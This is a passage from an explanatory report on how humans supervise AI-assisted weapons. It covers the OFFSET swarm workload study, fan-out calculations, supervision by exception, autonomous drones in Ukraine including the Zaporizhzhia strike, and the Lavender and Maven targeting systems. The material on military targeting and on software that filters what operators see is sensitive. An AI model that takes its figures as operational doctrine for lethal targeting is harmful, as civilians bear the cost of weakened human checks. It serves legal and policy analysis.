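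People may also answer more cautiously when they know researchers are studying them. Israeli personnel showed an aversion to machine advice in the experiment, but press reports describe officers in Gaza approving targets in as little as 20 seconds. Both could be accurate, because a person can distrust software in a questionnaire and still approve its output on a shift with a queue of targets waiting.

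Anger is even harder to simulate. According to the same reader's comment on Schneier's blog, Israeli participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Researchers can measure that feeling but could not ethically recreate its wartime causes, such as a friend's recent death.

Participants in these experiments chose for themselves how far to trust the advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force can make that choice for its staff, through procedures that require them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure may have no automation bias. She could doubt the recommendation and score well on every test of calibration, but still approve the strike because the recommendation is sufficient under her orders.

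## One operator supervising a hundred robots

The participants in those experiments judged one recommendation at a time. A person directing a swarm has to divide her attention among dozens of machines, any of which may need a decision while she is looking at another.

The first workload measurements from a physical swarm of this kind come from the last field exercise of the OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had several teams build swarms of small, cheap air and ground robots for operations in cities. The data in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) support the conclusion that one person can launch and redirect about a hundred robots if she does not have to judge what the robots find. The paper itself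 goes further and answers the question in its title with an emphatic yes.

### Choosing plays for a swarm

The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, with an icon for each vehicle. The commander could not see the real vehicles. The team wrote a mission plan before each shift, and the commander started it in stages, then ordered "tactics", such as surveying a building. Software usually picked the vehicles for each tactic, and the vehicles then planned their own routes. One tactic called for nearly sixty vehicles. In a news release from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

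The figure of a hundred includes simulated vehicles, which the commander handled the same way as real ones. On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles in a two-hour shift, up to 30 of them simulated. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed on the orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET team, which divided its human work into five roles. The team's swarm commander set the objectives but left direct control of the robots to others.

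Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload. They used a microphone, a noise meter, and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1 per cent) reached overload, equivalent to about 31 minutes in 17 hours.

The average is low partly because network faults kept vehicles on the ground for long stretches. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the team tried for 35 minutes to keep as many vehicles moving as it could. In that period, 70 of 432 estimates, or 16.2 per cent, were in the overload range.

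Both percentages are rough. The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used it for hours every week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model of a different task to estimate visual workload, although watching a swarm is mostly visual work. Stress also raises heart and breathing rates, which probably inflated some estimates. The study measured the commanders' workload but did not measure what they failed to notice.

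The commanders' own accounts are more informative about what made the job hard. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose vehicles. Once, this commander had to pick out the simulated quadcopters in the launch area and start only those, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. This was probably the closest the exercise came to a legal check, since the commander had to look at machines one by one and someone's safety depended on getting each answer right. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and occurred while the other commander was struggling with system faults rather than a large swarm.

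### Targets with labels on them

The commanders never had to decide who was a civilian, because DARPA had put printed square codes, similar to QR codes, on walls and boxes around the town. Each code stood for a hostile fighter, a non-combatant, explosives or a piece of intelligence. When a robot's camera read a code, the system looked it up in a table and showed the matching icon in the headset. The interface hid items it ranked as less relevant, though the commander could choose to display everything.

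The robots carried no real weapons and "neutralised" a hostile by exchanging a Bluetooth signal with it. An armed robot that automatically attacked a person its own camera had classified as hostile would be an autonomous weapon system, and its user would have to verify targets that carry no labels.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that sensors might add an unknown amount to the commander's workload if they make mistakes or report a confidence level. Live video could help a commander check a target, but in earlier exercises the team had found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited. Vehicles inside buildings lost contact, so the commander could not have checked a person indoors.

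### The fan-out formula

Engineers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the *fan-out*, a measure that Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, developed in the early 2000s. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard. The usual formula is:

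fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to others. The number of others is the neglect time (how long a robot can work unattended) divided by the interaction time (how long the operator must spend on each robot). Adding one for the first robot gives the total.

Suppose a drone can fly its mission for 120 seconds unattended and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. The fan-out is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7. If each interaction must also include a 40-second legal check, in which the operator looks at the target and the people near it, the interaction time rises to 60 seconds and the fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 60 + 1 = 3.

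This assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the time drones wait for the operator to the interaction time in the formula. If each drone waits 30 seconds on average because others need attention at the same moment, the result is 120 ÷ (60 + 30) + 1, or about 2.3 drones.

| Each interaction | Fan-out | Operators for 100 drones |
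|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 7 | 15 |
| 20 seconds plus a 40-second legal check | 3 | 34 |
| The same, plus 30 seconds of waiting | 2.3 | 50 |

These results are upper limits, because an operator working at full fan-out is busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Limiting the operator's workload to 70 per cent would cut the seven drones in the example to 4.9 and the three to 2.1.

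Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate how many robots people manage. They attribute this to operators acting on their own estimate of how long a robot can run unattended. An operator who expects trouble after 60 seconds will return early to a drone that could have run alone for 120, and in the example with the legal check she will handle two drones instead of three. An operator who overestimates that time will leave the drone waiting. Calibrated trust therefore affects how many machines a person can supervise, as well as how well she judges their advice.

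The formula also explains how the OFFSET commanders could supervise a hundred vehicles. A person who spent one minute on each of a hundred drones would take 100 minutes to get back to the first, but the OFFSET drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The commanders gave orders to groups, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of vehicles. A group order saves time when the same judgement applies to every vehicle in the group. One judgement might cover twenty drones sent against a tank column in open desert, but twenty drones over twenty streets would each need a separate judgement about who is nearby.

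### Noticing in time to cancel

Engineers define neglect time as how long a robot performs well without attention, but the duty to cancel or suspend an attack depends on how long a judgement about the target stays valid. A drone can fly perfectly for 120 seconds while people leaving a mosque fill the street below it. If the judgement holds for only 20 seconds and a new check takes 60, the formula gives 20 ÷ 60 + 1, or 1.3, so each drone needs its own operator even if its navigation software improves.

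Simultaneous changes make the problem worse. If the situation changes under three drones at once and each check takes a minute, the operator does not reach the third drone for two minutes. Article 57 requires cancellation only once the reason for it "becomes apparent", and that reason may not be apparent to anyone during those two minutes.

The operator may also not notice that something needs attention. In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Problems that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63 per cent of the drones' waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. Typically, a drone was circling for no reason or flying into a danger zone. The display showed these problems fairly plainly, whereas a change in who is standing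 beside a target would often be harder to see.

OFFSET produced a real case of a late recall on 17 November. At 1:31 p.m. the commander started a mission in gusty wind while the headset was not receiving data from the vehicles. Drones of one older model began to drop out of the sky almost immediately. Colleagues urged the commander to bring that model back, but the commander could not send orders until the data returned, and began the recall at 1:37. People had noticed the problem and wanted to stop, and the recall still came up to six minutes after the start. On another occasion positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, and a commander later said, "We were flying blind." (Some weapons have no link for a recall at all, in which case noticing the change does not help.)

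### Supervising by exception

The usual answer to these limits is supervision by exception, in which the machines operate on their own and software alerts the operator only when something seems to need a human decision. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) argue in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that the system should help direct the operator's attention, because attending to an urgent task too late may cause a catastrophe. With a hundred machines, it is hard to see an alternative, since a person who tries to watch them all will see very little of each.

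Cummings and Mitchell tested four designs for controlling several drones. In one, the software armed and fired each drone's weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. A plan had already assigned the targets, so these were not strictly autonomous weapons, but the operator had the same role as in supervised operation. This design did best. Accounting for waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could control by 36 per cent, compared with up to 67 per cent for the other designs. However, only three people used each design, and the researchers measured waiting, not whether operators vetoed the right shots.

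The main objection is that the software then selects what the human sees. If it wrongly classifies a farmer, with high confidence, as a fighter, it does not alert the operator. The operator reviews the low-confidence cases but never sees the confident errors, which most need a second opinion.

Directing people's attention to one thing takes it away from others. In Cummings and Mitchell's least successful design, the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing.

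Operators can also misread a lack of updates from the robots. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 51 people supervised a simulated swarm searching for survivors, as part of work on systems that send an update only when something has noticeably changed. Sending fewer updates saves bandwidth and attention, but when none arrives, the operator cannot tell whether nothing has changed, the sensors missed a change, or the link has failed. The crew of the Gettysburg made a similar mistake when they treated the absence of a friendly signal as information although the equipment was down.

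The number of operators also limits how many alerts the software can usefully raise. Suppose each alert takes a minute to check and the operator should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. She can then handle 42 alerts an hour, so each of a hundred drones can send her an alert only about once every two hours and 23 minutes. In a crowded city, the drones would surely encounter doubtful cases more often than that. The force would have to add operators, let alerts wait, or make the software less sensitive. The last option is the cheapest, but it saves on staff by accepting more doubt about whether a person is a civilian.

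Supervision by exception is still defensible if the design allows for these failures. Where civilians may be present, an unanswered alert should stop the attack, so that an overloaded operator misses a target instead of killing someone by default. This rule would work poorly for a ship with a missile seconds away. The system could also regularly show the operator a random sample of cases it did not flag, which would give the force some idea of what the filter misses.

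### When the swarm changes size

A swarm in combat loses drones and receives new ones, often suddenly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied this with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and they had to report its colour and rate their workload.

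When the swarm grew or shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, accuracy hardly changed, but people tended to report a higher workload after a decrease than when the size stayed the same. When the size changed by eight or more drones, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Some participants described large increases as stressful or panic-inducing. The task was much simpler than running a mission, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring. Still, the result suggests that an operator is worse at spotting a change just after many drones have joined the swarm, which may be when an attack is beginning.

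Other researchers want the system to detect overload and respond to it. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) used wearable sensors and an eye tracker to try to forecast the workload of people supervising a simulated human-robot team. Adams's group had earlier built a laboratory system that took over some of a person's tasks when workload estimates showed overload. Handing over tasks this way makes sense for tracking fuel or answering routine messages. But if the tasks include checking targets, the machine would take over the legal judgement at the busiest moment of the attack, when the person may have the most reason to hesitate.

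### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon now plans to use many more drones. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A team called Project Agincourt is to prepare it over the following year. The Pentagon has also asked for $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million the year before, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026).

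The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and creating it requires legislation. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial operating capability. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

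Vincent reports no planned ratio of operators to drones. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* likewise describes a shift away from costly conventional weapons. The cheapest drone in the OFFSET swarm cost about $750. When drones are this cheap, their supervisors become a large part of the expense, which creates strong pressure to give each supervisor more drones.

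The plan's provisions on careers may be its least prominent part but the most useful for compliance. In 2023 the second OFFSET team noted that the US military had no job category for swarm operators. Hegseth has since announced new occupational frameworks and career paths for what he calls "autonomous warfighters", and the memo requires Project Agincourt to direct the services on robotics career fields by 4 December. A recognised job could come with a training standard and a tested limit on how many armed drones one person may supervise in a given setting.

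Such a limit would have to come from exercises with unlabelled people in the target area, because the formula cannot predict how operators will share the work. In the last shift at Fort Campbell, the two OFFSET commanders ran the swarm together and split their team's part of the town between them. One said this lowered the workload, but the other said it increased the workload, partly because it was hard to tell which of them had caused what was happening near the boundary between their areas.

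## Drones in Ukraine that complete the attack themselves

In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that pilots expect to lose contact with their drones, often in the last seconds of an attack. Both armies now use software that can finish the attack without the pilot. Most drones with this software strike an object the pilot has already chosen. A few search for a target themselves, and in July 2026 one of these killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

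### Holding a target the pilot chose

With "target lock", the pilot finds a target through the drone's camera and marks it. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if the target moves or the radio link fails. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Russia and Ukraine have shown growing interest in such drones since at least mid-2023. A drone with target lock is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person selects the target.

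Soldiers describe target lock as everyday equipment. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a soldier with the call sign Mex recalls hitting a tank through heavy interference: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses operations for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that many Ukrainian drones have the feature. Target lock also helps when there is no jamming. The Hornet, a strike drone, connects to its pilot through a satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break that connection, leaving the pilot unable to abort the attack.

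How often pilots rely on AI guidance is less clear. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The total may still be small if there were few such strikes in January. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability* judged early claims about two videos of "automated" drones overblown, since an autopilot may only have kept each drone on course after the link broke.

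Manufacturers make larger claims. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its add-on module raises hit rates two to five times. That figure would not show how often a drone hits the object its pilot marked rather than a similar one nearby, which is what matters for civilians. If a truck passes behind trees and the software starts tracking a different truck on the other side, the drone hits a target the pilot did not choose.

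Some products also find the target for the pilot. *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* (UA.News) describes software that, according to its maker, draws a rectangle around possible targets, including ones the pilot might miss, and attacks after the pilot confirms. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026) quotes a user who is delighted that such software can spot a target a kilometre away that "you may not even see". But a pilot who cannot see the object cannot verify it, so confirming the rectangle in that case resembles what the Patriot crew did when it accepted a missile symbol.

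### Drones that search for themselves

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), people had programmed one of the drones to go to the station, where its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed two men and a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets.

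Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators think nobody was flying the drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained Nvidia minicomputers whose unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of objects to attack.

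The missing antennas show that no pilot was steering by radio. The stronger claim that software selected the targets rests mainly on code that Ukrainian experts examined and described to reporters. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The evidence is good for a wartime incident, though nearly all of it comes from one side.

Faulty steering, rather than a mistake in recognition, may have caused the three deaths, since the drone missed what it was probably aiming at. The first legal problem arose before launch, when someone chose a petrol station as the target. Air-defence officials in the city say Russia has been aiming these drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment centres. A petrol station can become a military objective if it fuels army vehicles, but if this one did not, the attack was unlawful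 however well the software worked.

Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had recently fired as defence minister, told Kramer that a drone that chooses targets without a radio connection had been used in strikes in Crimea but was not in mass production (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, 2026).

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communication links, searched an area and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування* (2026) adds that piloted drones flew over afterwards and found a couple of dead soldiers, and the developers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. This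 is weak evidence, because many other weapons kill people on that front.

Zhluktenko says that all the systems now in the field keep a person substantially involved, especially in choosing the target. But an expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks that software helps to select targets in practically every long-range Ukrainian strike on Russian supply lines. The two may be describing different drones, or using "select" differently. "Autonomous" is also ambiguous, since it can mean simply that a drone navigates without GPS. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the analyst Rob Lee says that Russia now sends AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, and that automatic recognition still makes many errors.

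### What the operator has to foresee

Someone who launches a drone that searches for its own target makes the last human decision before anyone has seen that target. Operators of such systems define a set of targets and a "kill box", as Kahn (2025) puts it in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. She argues that leaving technical detail to machines could, in a perfect world, give people more time for larger questions such as compliance with the law. A planner with a map, an hour and a colleague to argue with may judge better than a pilot with a flickering picture, but the planner has to predict what will be there when the drone attacks.

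To do that, the planner needs an accurate mental model of the weapon, meaning an understanding of what it will do in each situation and how it fails. Besides the hit rate, the planner needs to know which civilian vehicles the software confuses with military ones, how it performs in snow or smoke, and what the weapon does if it finds no target. For the Zaporizhzhia drone, the most useful fact would have been how far it tends to miss by.

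Such a model is difficult to form because experience in one place may mislead in another. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, warns in a 2026 policy paper that recognition software can be wrong with high confidence in surroundings unlike those in its training data, with no sign that anything has changed. The paper gives the example of software trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly in Russia or Germany. A Ukrainian unit that stays in one place might have the same problem as the landscape changes between July and January.

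People normally correct their mental model of a weapon by watching what it does. A drone without a link sends back no video, so its user may never learn whether it hit an army truck or a civilian van. A second drone can film the result, as reportedly happened near Chasiv Yar, but the user may not be able to tell from a burnt-out wreck what the software mistook it for. Without a way to check results, a unit could use a weapon for months and learn little about its errors.

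The planner also needs to know the area, including whether the residents have left, when buses run and where people shelter. The Zaporizhzhia drone exploded near people sheltering at an apartment building, so knowing who used the petrol station would not have been enough.

### Three minutes or an hour

Even good knowledge of an area goes out of date. Suppose that civilians enter the target area once an hour on average, independently and at random times. The chance that at least one arrives during a period of *t* hours is:

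P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the average number of arrivals per hour, which is 1, and e is about 2.718. The formula comes from dividing the period into many tiny slices and multiplying the chances that nobody arrives in each. For three minutes, *t* is 0.05 and P is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 per cent. For an hour, P is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. It is not 100 per cent because nobody arrives in some hours, while two or three people arrive in others.

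If the software mistakes one arrival in ten for a target, λ for mistaken targets falls to 0.1 per hour, and the same formula gives the last column:

| Time since someone last looked | At least one civilian arrives | Software mistakes at least one for a target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 1 minute | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 3 minutes | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30 minutes | 39% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 10% |
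| 3 hours | 95% | 26% |

The first row roughly describes target lock. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September, drones had to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 20 seconds. Lawyers worry less about target lock than about searching, mainly because very little changes in that time.

The relevant time runs from when someone last looked at the area, which may be long before the drone begins its search. A drone that flies for 57 minutes and searches for three belongs in the one-hour row unless something else is watching the target. The formula does not account for people who arrive and then leave. If traffic is evenly spread, doubling the area doubles λ, which has the same effect as doubling the time and raises the one-hour figure from 63 to 86 per cent.

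People rarely arrive at random. If the same number of people come in families of four, a family arrives every four hours on average, and the chance of an arrival within an hour falls to 22 per cent, but a strike may kill all four. An air-raid alert can empty a street or fill a shelter beside it, and rescuers come after a first explosion. A planner who knows these patterns can predict arrivals better than the formula, but may do worse without that knowledge.

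### Jamming, danger and tiredness

Jamming affects the pilot's judgement before it cuts the link. A pilot who expects to lose the picture has a reason to lock on early, while the target is still small and blurred on the screen. If most links fail near the target, it is also unsafe to rely on stopping the drone later, so the pilot should decide whether to attack as if recall were impossible, even if the drone can in principle accept a recall command.

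Crews have good reason to hurry. Kramer writes that drone pilots have become prime targets. The commander of a unit called the Hornets told reporters, in an article that the Pulitzer Center published, that drones had destroyed fourteen of the unit's vehicles near Pokrovsk in a short period, and that crews now try not to drive to their positions. The enemy can't use a drone with no radio link to locate its operator, so the operator may be able to make decisions in greater safety. The danger to pilots impairs their judgement, but it is also one of the best arguments for weapons that don't need a pilot.

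There is less direct evidence about tiredness. An operator who calls himself Push told NPR that he launches long-range strikes almost every night (Michigan Public, 2026). His commander said that setting up used to take half a day and is now like a Formula 1 pit stop. This routine suggests broken sleep and little time to reconsider a mission, but it does not prove that either has caused a mistake.

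In a 2000 review of laboratory research, Yvonne Harrison and James Horne found that lack of sleep impairs decisions involving surprises or a change of plan more than it impairs familiar tasks with clear rules. A tired operator might therefore complete the launch checklist correctly but fail to consider that cars could be queuing at the target. Rested planners elsewhere could consider such possibilities, provided that the launch crew can still refuse to launch when it knows something they don't.

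### One attack or several

The law requires precautions for each "attack", but Additional Protocol I does not define where one attack ends and the next begins. Some lawyers treat activating a weapon, or a whole group of weapons, as one attack, much as a barrage of many shells is one attack. The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack, but requires the user to judge all of them at activation.

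Suppose a commander sends ten searching drones against ten military trucks. Nine trucks are in empty fields, and the tenth is beside a market, where a strike would probably kill four civilians. If the ten strikes count as one attack, the commander weighs four deaths against ten trucks and might find that acceptable. If each strike is a separate attack, the four deaths are weighed against only the truck beside the market, and they look excessive.

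A commander who assesses each drone separately can also miss the combined risk to civilians. Suppose each of ten drones has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a particular civilian van for a military truck, and all ten see the van. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Drones that run the same software would tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure is probably between 10 and 65 per cent.

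Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separated military objectives in a town or other built-up area as a single objective. A commander therefore may not treat trucks scattered across a city as one target just because the drones are launched together.

The dispute remains open outside towns. The main worry about the broad view is that it puts no natural limit on how large an attack can be. Richard Moyes of the organisation Article 36 has argued that if an "attack" can be large enough, one human judgement at the start could cover a machine's strikes on any number of targets. The broad view is more convincing when the drones share one objective. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike. Most lawyers would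 probably call that one attack.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

Article 57 requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, but nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that has no link to its operator. The ICRC therefore wants restrictions on the weapons as well as human supervision. In August 2026 it asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. The second limit would rule out targets such as the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Limits on area and duration, which the draft text in Geneva also addresses, would reduce how far ahead the user has to forecast.

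The usual reply is that artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, and nobody thinks Article 57 outlaws artillery. This is correct in that a duty to stop an attack when a problem becomes apparent does not clearly require every weapon to be stoppable at every moment. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* lists wordings that scholars have considered, from an ability to cancel or suspend attacks up to control "at all times", and prefers the strict end of that range. Requiring control at all times, if applied literally to all weapons, would prohibit ordinary shells as well as drones that continue on target lock after jamming cuts their link.

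But a shell lands within a minute or so, at a place that someone chose, and the gunners can decide not to fire the next one. In the example above, the probability that a civilian arrives is 1.7 per cent during that minute and 63 per cent during an hour's search. Long-range missiles are a harder comparison for the ICRC, because some fly for an hour or more and cannot be recalled. Their planners also rely on stale information about who is near the target, but they know which building the missile should hit.

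Kramer reports that some experts argue weapons should one day be required to carry AI, because a drone, unlike a shell, can observe the target area before it strikes. This would be an advantage if the software broke off the attack whenever it detected civilians, but software that recognises only propane tanks would not detect a student running past them.

The duty to choose means that limit civilian harm probably matters more here than the duty to cancel an attack, and it may require a weapon that the operator can watch and stop. Such a weapon is sometimes available despite jamming, because both armies fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot disrupt. Where a cable can reach, the pilot can keep watching and turn the drone away.

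States have previously restricted weapons that nobody can recall. A Hague convention of 1907 prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lose control of them. It also prohibits torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. A similar rule for drones would require the warhead to disarm once the drone had lost its target, though that might not have saved anyone in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone hit the wall on its approach.

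## Gaza and Iran: approving targets proposed by software

Israel has used Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza, and the United States used the Maven Smart System against Iran in 2026. These are decision-support systems, so a person has to approve each attack. Unlike someone who launches a searching drone in Ukraine, the officer who approves a proposal knows which person or building the weapon is meant to hit. She usually also has more time than a Patriot crew, because a house or a naval base poses no immediate threat to her position. Verifying the target under Article 57 should therefore be easier than in the earlier cases, but insiders from both wars have described officers skipping much of this verification.

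### Lavender and the 20-second review

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published their accounts in +972 Magazine in April 2024, in the article *‘Lavender’*. According to Fortune (2024), the magazine also shared the accounts with The Guardian.

The officers said Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of either group. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people, a number that depended on where the army set the threshold. One officer said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the software began to propose police officers and civil defence workers.

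About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked by hand and found that it had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without studying the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was male, since the groups' military wings have no women.

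The Conversation describes two related tools: Habsora, known in English as the Gospel, which proposed buildings rather than people as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a person Lavender had marked came home.

In a statement to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definitions.

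Later reporting makes the first part of the denial hard to accept. A week after the Lavender story, The Guardian described a 2023 talk in which a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, explained how his team had used machine learning to find people who resembled known Hamas members. He also said that humans made the final decisions.

The second part of the denial concerns what the rules required, while Abraham's sources described what they did on their shifts. The Washington Post reported in December 2024, citing its sources, that each Lavender prediction originally needed support from two pieces of human intelligence, that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war, and that some soldiers attacked without any. If so, officers had a verification procedure, but the army weakened it just as the number of proposals grew.

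The staff measured the 10 per cent error rate against the army's own idea of an operative. In the ICRC's view, attackers may target a member of an armed group at any time only if he has a continuous combat function, which excludes people who do purely political or administrative work. By that standard, some of the people the army counted as correct matches may have been civilians.

### 206 hours or 37,000

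If officers spent 20 seconds reviewing each of the 37,000 people, the work would take about 206 hours. Twenty officers working ten hours a day would finish in about a day. At one hour per person, the same officers would need 185 days.

An hour per person was feasible, though. Two hundred reviewers could have finished in less than three weeks, and the army did not have to attack everyone on the list at once. Officers spent twenty seconds on each person because of what someone had decided about staffing and pace well before they opened the files.

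If the error rate applies to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Checking that a target is male catches only the women listed by mistake. Women would be about half of the 3,700 if the errors were a random selection of adults, but the wrongly marked people whom the officers described, such as police officers and civil defence workers, were probably mostly men. So most of the errors would have passed the review.

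These figures are illustrations, not a count of deaths, because the list changed constantly, the 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own work, and nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked.

Officers also have to verify more than a person's identity. Abraham's sources said that hours could pass between an alert that a man had come home and the strike on his house, and that he had sometimes left by then. The strike then killed his family or neighbours and had no military purpose. The sources also said that the army often did not assess whom a strike on a junior operative had killed. Reviewers therefore had little chance to learn how often they were wrong.

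### How the US military used Maven in Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a programme for labelling objects in drone footage. It is now a platform, built by Palantir, in which staff manage most of the steps that lead to a strike. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield in Iran. By his account, it also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and drew up courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munition (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

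The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model Palantir had built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes. Palantir maintains that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

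Maven is promoted mainly for its speed. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg investigation in which people familiar with a Pentagon inquiry said that preparing target lists used to take staff hours, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven helped cut much of this work to minutes. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an Army corps using Maven had matched the output of a roughly 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to pursue or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

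US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of these targets in advance, so the rate of strikes does not show how quickly officers approved them.

None of these figures shows whether the targets were right. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. The software has changed a lot since then, so those numbers are a poor guide to its performance in 2026.

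### The school in Minab

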